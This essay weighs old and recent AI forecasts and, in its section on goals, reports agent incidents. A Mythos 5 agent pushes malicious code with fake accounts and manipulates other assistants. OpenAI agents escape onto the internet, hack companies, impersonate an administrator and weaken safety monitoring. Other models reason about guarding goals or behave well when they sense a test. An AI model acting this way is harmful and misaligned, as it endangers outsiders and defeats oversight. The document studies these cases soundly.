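In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, 1a3orn (2023) picked out the predictions on which strong evidence had since emerged. 1a3orn judged each by whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's followers would have been more surprised by events. Five items seemed fairly clear.

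Yudkowsky won on Cyc, a project to build AI by entering millions of facts about the world by hand. Hanson admired its size and expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing, and today's language models don't use it. Yudkowsky also won, more narrowly, on whether AI would come before emulations of human brains. Hanson thought emulations were slightly more likely to come first, but both men were very unsure about dates.

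Hanson forecast better than Yudkowsky on whether AI systems could share what they learn. In 2008 every project had its own design, and Yudkowsky expected even two AIs of the same design to store their thoughts in what were, in effect, different languages. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had for cars and other inventions, which would make sharing easier. Most leading systems did converge on one design, the transformer, and engineers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another. Hanson also forecast better on whether an improvement to one system would help others, for much the same reason, since a better transformer helps with speech and images as well as text.

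The fifth item was the role of computing power, which 1a3orn considered perhaps the central trend of the past dozen years. Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, could probably run a mind about as smart as a person. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods "more vigorously", which describes AlexNet well. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in training doubled about every six months.

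1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, but thought a reader could reasonably call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. Some of the scored statements were made after the 2000s. The book's table of contents shows that Hanson's remark about hardware comes from 2011, and that several of Yudkowsky's statements about computing power come from the 2013 report, after AlexNet. A reader in 2008 therefore could not have seen the hardware remark, which is Hanson's best line. Yudkowsky still loses the item, because his estimate about desktop computers is from 2008.

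Grading only one document also leaves out what the two men said elsewhere. Hanson once informally asked experts how far their fields had come towards human ability, and used their answers to forecast about 300 years. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has criticised this survey. One of the experts, Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogy, estimated that her field had come 5 percent of the way in 20 years, which at a constant rate implies 400 years in total. In 2022 Christiano gave a language model ten of the letter puzzles used in Mitchell's field, and it got nine right. Hanson would look worse if 1a3orn had included the survey.

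### The trouble with "less surprised"

Yudkowsky believes he won the debate. In a later conversation with Ngo, which 1a3orn quotes, he said that "reality was far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer on the Eliezer-Robin axis". He meant that GPT-3, an early large language model, had a simpler design and wider abilities than even he had told Hanson to expect. He recalled arguing that humans can design cars even though they have only a visual cortex and no "Car Design Cortex".

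1a3orn searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find this argument. Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere, since the book prints only some of the comments on the original posts. Or he may have remembered his forecast as closer to the outcome than it was, as most of the students in Fischhoff and Beyth's study of Nixon's trips did. 1a3orn did find a prediction that any AI able to do biology research like a person could learn many other jobs too. This prediction is about the range of an AI's abilities and doesn't specify how simple its design would be.

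In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), the blogger Jotto999 complained that Yudkowsky implied he was a better forecaster than his record could show. Zack M. Davis commented on the post that explaining afterwards why what happened is less surprising on your own view is "not hugely more difficult than rationalizing your views in the first place." A later reviewer of 1a3orn's post distinguished forecasters, who write down what will happen, from astrologers, who write things that readers will later take for correct predictions. The reviewer added that if people still argue about how a prediction turned out, it may have been astrology.

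The test is sound if people have stated probabilities. If Yudkowsky gave an event a probability of 80 percent and Hanson gave it 45 percent, and the event happened, the result favours Yudkowsky's view by 80 to 45, or about 1.8 to 1. Their probabilities for brain emulation may have been about this close, which would explain why 1a3orn thought that item counted for only a little. For Cyc, neither man gave a number. Suppose Yudkowsky was 90 percent sure that it would fail. Its failure favours him by 3 to 1 if Hanson would have said 30 percent, but by 18 to 1 if Hanson would have said 5 percent. The grader has to guess both probabilities long after everyone has learned that Cyc failed.

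A forecast with no date or probability can still be graded if it gives the order of two events. Davis quoted Hanson's forecast that AIs able to use Cyc's database would come "well before" AIs able to use ordinary human writing. That was wrong on any reading.

### How one item changes sides

The score for the item about sharing depends heavily on how the item is worded. When 1a3orn scored it in Hanson's favor, one reader was surprised because they had expected it to go to Yudkowsky. This reader said that exchanging knowledge between two language models seemed "approximately impossible". Another reader agreed, because companies mostly train each new system from scratch and throw the old one away.

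A third reader cited research in which people combined language models by averaging the numbers that store what they have learned. But this works only if the models share a starting point and the early part of their training, which rules out most pairs of large models. People can also train one model on text that another produces, though whether that counts as sharing thoughts depends on the definition. Hanson was right if the forecast was that people would reuse parts of trained systems, but Yudkowsky has the better case if it was about two separately trained minds swapping what they know.

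That one change reverses the total. 1a3orn did not decide the result by counting items, but a simple count shows how easily the result could change. The count also changes if the grader combines the two items about sharing, which is reasonable because both depend on whether designs converge.

| Item | 1a3orn's verdict | Sharing items merged | Sharing means swapping between separate minds |
|---|---|---|---|
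| Cyc | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
| AI before brain emulation | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky |
| Sharing learned content | Hanson | Hanson | Yudkowsky |
| Sharing improvements | Hanson | (merged) | Hanson |
| Role of computing power | Hanson | Hanson | Hanson |
| Total | Hanson 3–2 | 2–2 | Yudkowsky 3–2 |

A forecaster's score also depends on how much weight each topic gets. 1a3orn thought that computing power should count for more than Cyc. A reader replied that Hanson's admiration for Cyc mattered because it followed from his belief that intelligence needs a lot of separate engineering for different skills. On that reading, his mistake about Cyc was also a mistake about deep learning.

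Christiano declined to name an overall winner. In his comments on Jotto999's post, he thought Yudkowsky had done unusually well on general-purpose methods and on how far AI would get, but badly on whether a small group could suddenly take over the world. Judging each question separately seems more informative than giving a total, since a point awarded for Cyc doesn't help a reader who wants to know about takeoff.

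### Forecasts with numbers and dates

Recent forecasts are much easier to score. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked 18 months of them, including his own forecasts from a panel he joined in August 2025 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The table gives some of the results. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are tests of mathematics and programming, and superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

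| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
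| When AI solves an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's figure of 32 percent was specific enough for a reader to see that he was wrong, by how much and in which direction. Because several groups answered the same questions, Todd could also compare them. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of events the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

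Forecasters who record numbers can also find out why they went wrong. Unlike Fischhoff and Beyth's students, who forgot their surprises, Todd had his old numbers in front of him. He had been unsure whether AI would keep to the faster trend that began in 2024 or fall back to the older one, and often picked a figure halfway between. He corrected this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

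Even so, his results are weaker evidence about his calibration than they seem. Three of his five panel forecasts fell inside the ranges he had given. If he meant to be 80 percent sure of each range and the questions were independent, he would do this badly or worse by chance about a quarter of the time. But the questions were not independent, because one unexpectedly fast year for AI pushes most of the answers in the same direction.

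The choice of forecasts also affects the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. By August 2026 five had been settled, and only one had come true. The misses included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Those results alone would suggest that people expect too much from AI. Todd scored panels and surveys, where people answer questions chosen by someone else, and found that the respondents expected too little.

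Graders also have to decide how to combine the results. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described month by month how AI might become superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the scenario, checked its numerical predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They found that AI was advancing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. The first figure came from averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent from the same data. This range is wide, but by every figure AI was advancing quickly, though more slowly than predicted, whereas the scores for the Hanson debate disagree on who won.

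### How the earlier verdicts have aged

The events of 2025 and 2026 have strengthened the verdict in Yudkowsky's favor on Cyc. Hanson once called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical design, but systems that start by learning from huge amounts of text now solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The verdict on brain emulation is also stronger, because these systems have made this progress while nobody is close to emulating a human brain.

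Later evidence has also strengthened the verdicts in favor of Hanson on computing power and Christiano on small teams. In 2022 Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, argued that ten good people could still keep up with the largest AI projects, as OpenAI's small early teams had. When OpenAI released GPT-4 the next year, it credited almost 300 people, and Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view. Companies with a combined revenue of $100 billion a year are even less like the "brain in a box in a basement" that Yudkowsky described in 2011. Todd lists the extra computing power that models use while answering questions as one of the four drivers of recent progress, so hardware now matters after training too.

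One judgment in Hanson's favour has become weaker. In 2023 1a3orn thought it too hard to say whether Hanson or Yudkowsky was right about the importance of accumulated human knowledge. Yudkowsky could point to AlphaGo Zero, a program that became the best Go player in the world in 2017 without studying any human games. Hanson's supporters could point to language models, which learn from human writing. One reader of 1a3orn's post sided with Hanson because the leading systems imitated experts and "mostly don't make new knowledge themselves". The systems still begin with human writing, as Hanson would have expected, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, so the reader's claim about new knowledge no longer holds.

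Garfinkel's verdict on fast takeoff has held up only in part. In 2022 he thought it very likely that Yudkowsky's forecast would fail, and AI has since improved over years, in public, at several rival companies. This is strong evidence against the idea that a small project would build advanced AI alone in a basement. It is weaker evidence against a sudden jump near the end, which would begin only when AI could do most of the work of improving itself. In *AI 2027*, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, this step would run from late 2027 to the middle of 2029, and they expect it to come later if growth in computing power slows. That would be far slower than the "weeks or hours" Yudkowsky used to define a fast takeoff in the 2008 debate, but within the two years he said his argument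 could allow.

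## How much of the early case today's AI systems have confirmed

The early writers guessed when advanced AI would arrive and described how it would behave. Some systems are now capable enough to compare with that description. Companies run AI models as agents, which work on a task for hours with little supervision and can often use the internet. These agents' behavior in 2025 and 2026 supports some of the six claims in the early case much better than others.

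### Smarter-than-human AI

The claim that people could build smarter-than-human AI this century is nearly settled, with 74 years of the century left. AI now solves important open problems in mathematics. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, an anniversary review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found by March 2026 that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state.

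AI has also become much better at long practical tasks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it would take a human expert. In January 2026 the best model it had measured succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take an engineer around five hours. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted that this task length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by early March a model released two and a half months after the first had reached about 12 hours. At the pace of the previous six years, that increase would have taken about eight months.

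The 12-hour figure is very imprecise, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. In November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

No system yet meets Good's definition, which required surpassing people at every intellectual activity. According to Wennerberg (2026) in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects that some time in 2027 an AI will be able to match an AI company's staff at research. A war or a worldwide ban might delay this, but neither would show that people were unable to build such a machine. Someone who gave the first claim a 12 percent chance in 2008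 should now be almost certain of it.

### A sudden jump inside one project

Yudkowsky imagined a small team with modest hardware, and this part of the second claim has proved wrong. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, pointed out in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that the largest training runs by then used tens of thousands of specialised chips. She also recalled Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and Einstein's. It instead spent years there, and improved fairly predictably as companies added computing power.

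Defenders of the prediction that AI ability would jump suddenly can cite its progress in games. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a restatement of the extinction argument by people at Yudkowsky's institute, notes that AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. But Go is a narrow skill, and progress in general ability has been slower, which has given people time to debate it.

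One large company could still pull far ahead of the others. AI companies keep stronger models for their own use, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford estimates that they run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as an outside user does. If one of these companies began to jump ahead, outsiders might not see it for some time.

Such a jump would probably depend on AI doing AI research, and METR has tried to measure how much of that already happens. A small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 percent of the speed-up.

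The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

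Even so, the result surprised people who follow the subject closely. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the speed-up several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo had found that AI was progressing more slowly than in that scenario.

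Doubling the pace of research doesn't amount to a fast takeoff unless the acceleration compounds. If it does, superintelligence could arrive within a year on what Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls a naive extrapolation. A simple calculation, with invented assumptions, shows what this depends on. Measure progress in years at the old pace, and suppose research now runs at twice that pace. If each further year's worth of progress doubles the speed again, the first takes 6 months, the next 3 months, the next 6 weeks, and so on:

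6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

The sum never passes 12 months, no matter how many years' worth of progress it includes. Real research would hit some limit first, but most of the progress would come rapidly at the end, much as Yudkowsky described.

Now suppose that research gets harder as it advances, so that each doubling of speed requires twice as much progress as the one before. The first doubling requires one year's worth of progress at twice the original speed, the second requires two years' worth at four times that speed, and the third requires four years' worth at eight times that speed, so each takes 6 months. After two years and four doublings, AI would have made 15 years' worth of progress without a sudden jump in any particular week.

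The second case might satisfy the two-year version of Yudkowsky's argument, but it would refute the version in which everything happens in hours or weeks. If research gets harder faster than this, the acceleration fades and both versions fail. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Nobody has observed a fast takeoff so far, but the evidence for one is stronger than it was a year ago.

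### Goals and the means of reaching them

The best-documented case of AI agents overstepping their instructions comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a test of hacking ability. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, an agent had acted against real people or organisations outside the test. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

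The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to manipulate other AI coding assistants. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

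AISI's researchers then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically replaces that text with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue from there on a simulated internet. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

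Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, and its reasons were poor. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep these files too. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. The researchers suspect a form of "motivated reasoning" that comes from training models to complete tasks.

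The researchers put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical barriers |
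| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical barriers |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs the model correctly wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.5's zero is also less reassuring than it looks, since the model mostly held back because an attack seemed impractical.

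These results fit a modest form of the orthogonality thesis, that greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring better behaviour. Among OpenAI's models, the attack rate rose with capability. Mythos 5.1, a later version of Mythos 5, almost never attacked, so training seems to make a large difference even between closely related models.

The stronger form of orthogonality concerns all possible minds, and commercial language models are a very small sample of those. They learn from human writing, which Collier says gives them human values and ways of thinking. She adds that when they have acted against people's interests, the motives have not been alien. A chatbot, for instance, flatters its users because flattery keeps them coming back, which makes the company money. Collier wrote before the incidents of 2026, but Mythos 5's excuses also resemble those of people who badly want to finish a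 job. Alien goals may still be possible, as Yudkowsky argued from his map of minds. But the evidence so far gives little reason to think that engineers will produce them by accident, and Aaronson still has a similar doubt.

The incidents support instrumental convergence more strongly. The fake accounts were not part of Mythos 5's task but a means of completing it. In some of the simulated runs, the model stopped only because it could not get past the check that blocks automated sign-ups. Omohundro had predicted this kind of resource-gathering.

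OpenAI's agents behaved similarly. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recount that some of them got out of the company's systems and onto the internet in May 2026, and that by July agents were hacking other companies. One group used an old German-language wiki as a message board to collaborate on tasks. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) describes an agent there that posed as an administrator by registering the same name with one letter swapped for a Cyrillic lookalike. He still thinks "rogue" is misleading, because it treats software like a person. In October OpenAI described two further cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring after treating ordinary instructions as permission.

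OpenAI suggested that these two cases might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation for them. AISI's researchers likewise think Mythos 5 was most likely trying to complete its assigned task. These readings are probably right, and they bear on whether the models have secret plans. But they don't rebut Omohundro, who argued that ordinary goals would lead to such behaviour.

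Omohundro also predicted that systems would guard their goals and protect themselves, but the evidence for these tendencies is weaker. In October 2026 the safety organisation Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a language model, sometimes reasoned without prompting about how its behaviour during training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo considered this a warning because a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals. The model may instead have been imitating its training text, which probably included years of discussion about AIs that guard their goals. Disabling a monitor could help a system survive, but it could also just remove an obstacle to the task.

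It is still unclear how easily developers can counteract these tendencies. Mythos 5's successors did far better in AISI's tests, but they were also more likely to notice that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If better training explains it, Omohundro's qualification "unless explicitly counteracted" matters a great deal, and the danger may be manageable. If the newer models behave well mainly when they suspect a test, the results are weak evidence of how they would act elsewhere.

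### Understanding values and acting on them

The claim that human values are hard to specify looks partly wrong given current systems. If someone asks a good language model whether a galaxy full of tiny smiling faces would be a fine outcome for humanity, the answer will be no, with an explanation. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett drew attention to this in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023).

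Barnett argued that the early texts had treated it as very hard to build a system that could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as a person can. He said GPT-4 could more or less do this for situations described in words, and people could check its answers. He concluded that one part of the problem had turned out easier than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had implied, and that they ought to say so and become somewhat more optimistic. He did not claim that AI is safe because it understands us.

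Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread them. They had always expected a very intelligent machine to understand human values, but they worried about what it would pursue. A con artist may know exactly what his victim cares about, and this makes him more dangerous. By their account, GPT-4's good answers were evidence about what it knew, and getting a machine to know human values had never been the hard part.

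Barnett's reading is fair to some of what people published in the 2000s. It fits Yudkowsky's hope in 2001 that better understanding might solve the problem, and Bostrom's worry about mistakes in designing the goal system. But the reply is fair to Yudkowsky's most developed version of the argument, since his 2008 example of the smile-seeking machine is about what an AI pursues.

AISI's experiment happens to test the difference between understanding and pursuing. The researchers gave Mythos 5 the same edited summaries and either let it continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer. With about four additions to the summary, it began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its rate of attack stayed the same. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where, if asked, they said that an attack would harm real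 people. The gap between the models' answers and their behavior was narrower when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, and it was clear in only three models.

This is good evidence for Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger's claim that a model can have the right answer available and not act on it. It doesn't show that the model has a different set of values underneath. The researchers suggest that training a model to answer questions well may not carry over fully to long, difficult tasks. Developers may be able to fix that.

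Barnett's point also has a practical use, despite the incident. If a model judges an attack correctly when asked, a second copy could review the first one's actions and report an attack. But the reviewer must not be misled by the first model's justifications. In a separate incident involving Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the behaviour because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable. Teaching a machine what people value has proved easier than much of the early writing suggested, but getting it to act on those values under pressure is still an unsolved problem.

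### Whether catastrophe is likely

People who agree about most of these facts still disagree about what they show. In their anniversary review, subtitled "One Year Closer", Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien present the year's events as steps towards the disaster the book predicted. *The Problem* states the underlying view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. The incidents of 2026 count in favour of this view because they show capable systems using deception to complete tasks, but none of them tests what a system far more capable than people would do.

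Collier mainly objects that the conclusion stayed the same while the technology changed. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that people would write AI by hand, and he expected its values to warp as it rapidly rewrote itself. By 2025 companies were "growing" AI by training it on data, and Yudkowsky and Soares's book gave this as the reason to expect strange values. They would answer that superintelligence is dangerous whatever method produces it. Collier anticipates this answer and asks why they then spend so much of the book on the details of current methods.

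People may keep a conclusion after its premises change because the argument is robust or because they are attached to the conclusion. Collier suspects that Yudkowsky is attached to his, but the fact that he kept it doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, if he would have predicted doom from both hand-written and trained AI, the success of trained AI is no evidence for doom. Similarly, if a doctor would predict that a patient will get worse whatever a blood test shows, a positive test can't support the prediction. The opacity of neural networks may be a good reason to worry now, but readers in 2008 didn't have that reason.

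Collier also argues that near-certain doom depends on a fast takeoff, which the book hardly defends. If AI improves gradually, people can study weaker systems and correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky denies that his argument needs a fast takeoff. The AISI case gives Collier some support, since the institute caught the behaviour, studied it and tightened its procedures before anyone was harmed. The OpenAI case is less reassuring, since its agents reached the internet in May and the company disclosed this only at the end of July, and then incompletely, by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien's account.

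Others accept that an AI might have strange goals but doubt that those goals would lead it to exterminate us. Transformer's *Book Review* (2025) objected that Yudkowsky and Soares don't adequately explain why they would, given that people have not exterminated monkeys. A reader replied that more than half of primate species are endangered because people want their land and timber. Both are right about monkeys, and the exchange shows that there are many possible outcomes between people losing control and everyone dying.

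The science writer Philip Ball rejects how the question is framed. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) argues that the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else, helped by a long tradition of tales about intelligent machines and by the myth of the lone genius. He was responding to the alarm that followed a young researcher's resignation from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent, and Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where such figures come from.

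That is a fair question, because people inside AI companies know more than outsiders about their models but have no data on extinctions. Several insiders who quote similar numbers may also be relying on the same few arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. However, a story that suits a company can still be true, and Ball's explanation fits the 2000s badly. When Bostrom and Yudkowsky first published the case, no industry was selling powerful AI that the story could promote.

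These disputes are hard to settle by waiting. Extinction would leave no one to judge the predictions, so any verdict people can record will favour the sceptics or remain open. People may also act on a warning and prevent what it predicted. AISI no longer gives agents internet access as standard in its hacking tests, so the absence of a similar incident there in 2027 would not show that the risk was imaginary. The same would apply if a treaty or safety method averted a catastrophe.

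Nor does our survival so far count for much. Take two observers in 2008, one who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 5 percent and one who put it at 50 percent. Suppose each thought that a tenth of that risk fell before 2027, since they expected dangerous AI to come later if it came at all. They then gave the following chances of getting this far safely:

- the first observer: 100% − 0.5% = 99.5%
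- the second observer: 100% − 5% = 95%

Our survival favours the first observer by a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 (99.5 divided by 95). A judge who had thought the two observers equally credible should now favour the first by 51 percent to 49. The second observer should lower her estimate for the rest of the century only from 50 percent to about 47. If Bostrom's caution about survivors is right, even these small changes are too large, because neither observer could have lived to see the alternative.

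The ratio is so small because both observers expected to be alive in 2026. Most people who worry about AI today would likewise expect to survive current models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

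Critics find it suspicious that the forecast is so hard to refute. Mechanize, an AI company that Barnett co-founded, makes this criticism in an essay reposted on LessWrong as *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*. Valentine (2025), a member of Yudkowsky's own community, raised a similar worry in *Consider chilling out in 2028*. He compared talk of AI doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever without getting higher, and proposed that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt basically like mid-2025. The proposal is sensible, but he admitted he couldn't define "basically like", and AI has already changed a great deal since he wrote it.

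Forecasts about the near future are easier to test. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. If humanity survives to 2036, that will favour someone who gave extinction a 5 percent chance over Soares by about 95 to 50, or nearly 2 to 1. This is much better evidence than the observers of 2008 can offer, but it is still far from decisive.

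Wennerberg quotes a November 2026 estimate by Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, of a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will prevent people from going about life normally within a year. Shlegeris includes wars and the release of biological weapons as well as extinction, so if the forecast came true, there would probably be survivors to grade it. If someone else gave the same events a 1 percent chance, a year without any of them would favour that person by only 99 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. If Shlegeris repeated his estimate every year, five such years would favour the other person by about 3 to 1, but a single disaster of this kind would favour Shlegeris by 20 to 1.

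## Telling good judgment from lucky foresight

Most forecasts of catastrophe will take years to settle, so many people decide whom to believe about the danger from AI by asking who was right about its progress. In 2026, two writers who had once dismissed the warnings published arguments of this kind.

In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Dylan Matthews (2026) recalls a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Matthews, then a journalist, was alarmed that most of them wanted to talk about AI, and he wrote an article warning that a speculative worry might distract the movement from helping the poor. He now says he was obviously wrong, and that he trusts the people who were predicting transformative AI and its dangers over a decade ago "much, much more" than he did then.

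Matthews calls this a "blunt heuristic" and notes that these people disagree widely among themselves. He thinks he should have taken the possibility of danger seriously in 2015, but not that he should have adopted anyone's exact view of it. His behaviour has also changed fairly little. When someone predicts that the economy will grow by 30 percent a year, he is now extremely sceptical by default, whereas in 2015 he would have dismissed the prediction outright.

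In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman (2026) argues that experts who call AI a con or a bubble say reasonable things but have been wrong for over a decade, while experts who think we are heading for catastrophe say things that sound insane but have been right. His main example of a bad record is Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry who got 25 of 26 predictions wrong by the engineer Dan Luu's count. His main example of a good record is Daniel Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots.

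Bregman agrees with the sceptics that the second group's successes concern what AI can do. Earlier in the year, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he also answered the objection that AI executives profit from dramatic forecasts. He wrote that academics with no stake in the industry had been bringing their estimates forward too.

### Progress and danger are separate questions

Bregman's two groups leave out people who expected rapid progress but not catastrophe. Kurzweil, for example, predicted human-level AI by 2029 and looked forward to it. If being right about AI progress were a reason to trust someone's views on its dangers, Kurzweil's optimism would deserve at least as much trust as Yudkowsky's pessimism. The heads of AI companies have also forecast recent progress fairly well, but few people worried about AI would defer to them on its risks.

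The philosopher Dan Williams also fits neither group. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he accepts that the worried forecasters have beaten many of their critics on capabilities. He still doubts that AI will soon improve itself very quickly, that the result will far surpass people at nearly everything, and that it will transform the world within a few years. But he thinks none of the arguments for doubt is decisive, so sceptics like him must admit they may be wrong. Zitron's mistakes don't weaken this position, because Williams never claimed that AI had stopped improving.

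Matthews also cites the very accurate predictions that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Cotra came 3rd and Wildeford 14th in a forecasting contest on that year's progress, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. But most of the other entrants were worried too. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10 percent chance that machines able to outdo workers at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Because most entrants shared this worry, the contest can identify good forecasters but can't show that worried people forecast better than others.

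### Right for the wrong reasons

A person can have good reasons for a true belief without those reasons having anything to do with its truth. Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, uses the example of a farmer who sees what looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is looking at a hairy dog, but there is a sheep in the field, hidden behind the dog.

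The philosopher Duncan Pritchard calls this veritic luck. A true belief is lucky in this sense if the person could easily have formed it on the same basis and been wrong. The sheep could have wandered off, and the farmer would still have believed it was there. Pritchard contrasts this with being lucky to have the evidence, which is harmless. If someone came across Good's 1965 paper by chance in a library, that is no reason to think less of the conclusions they drew from it.

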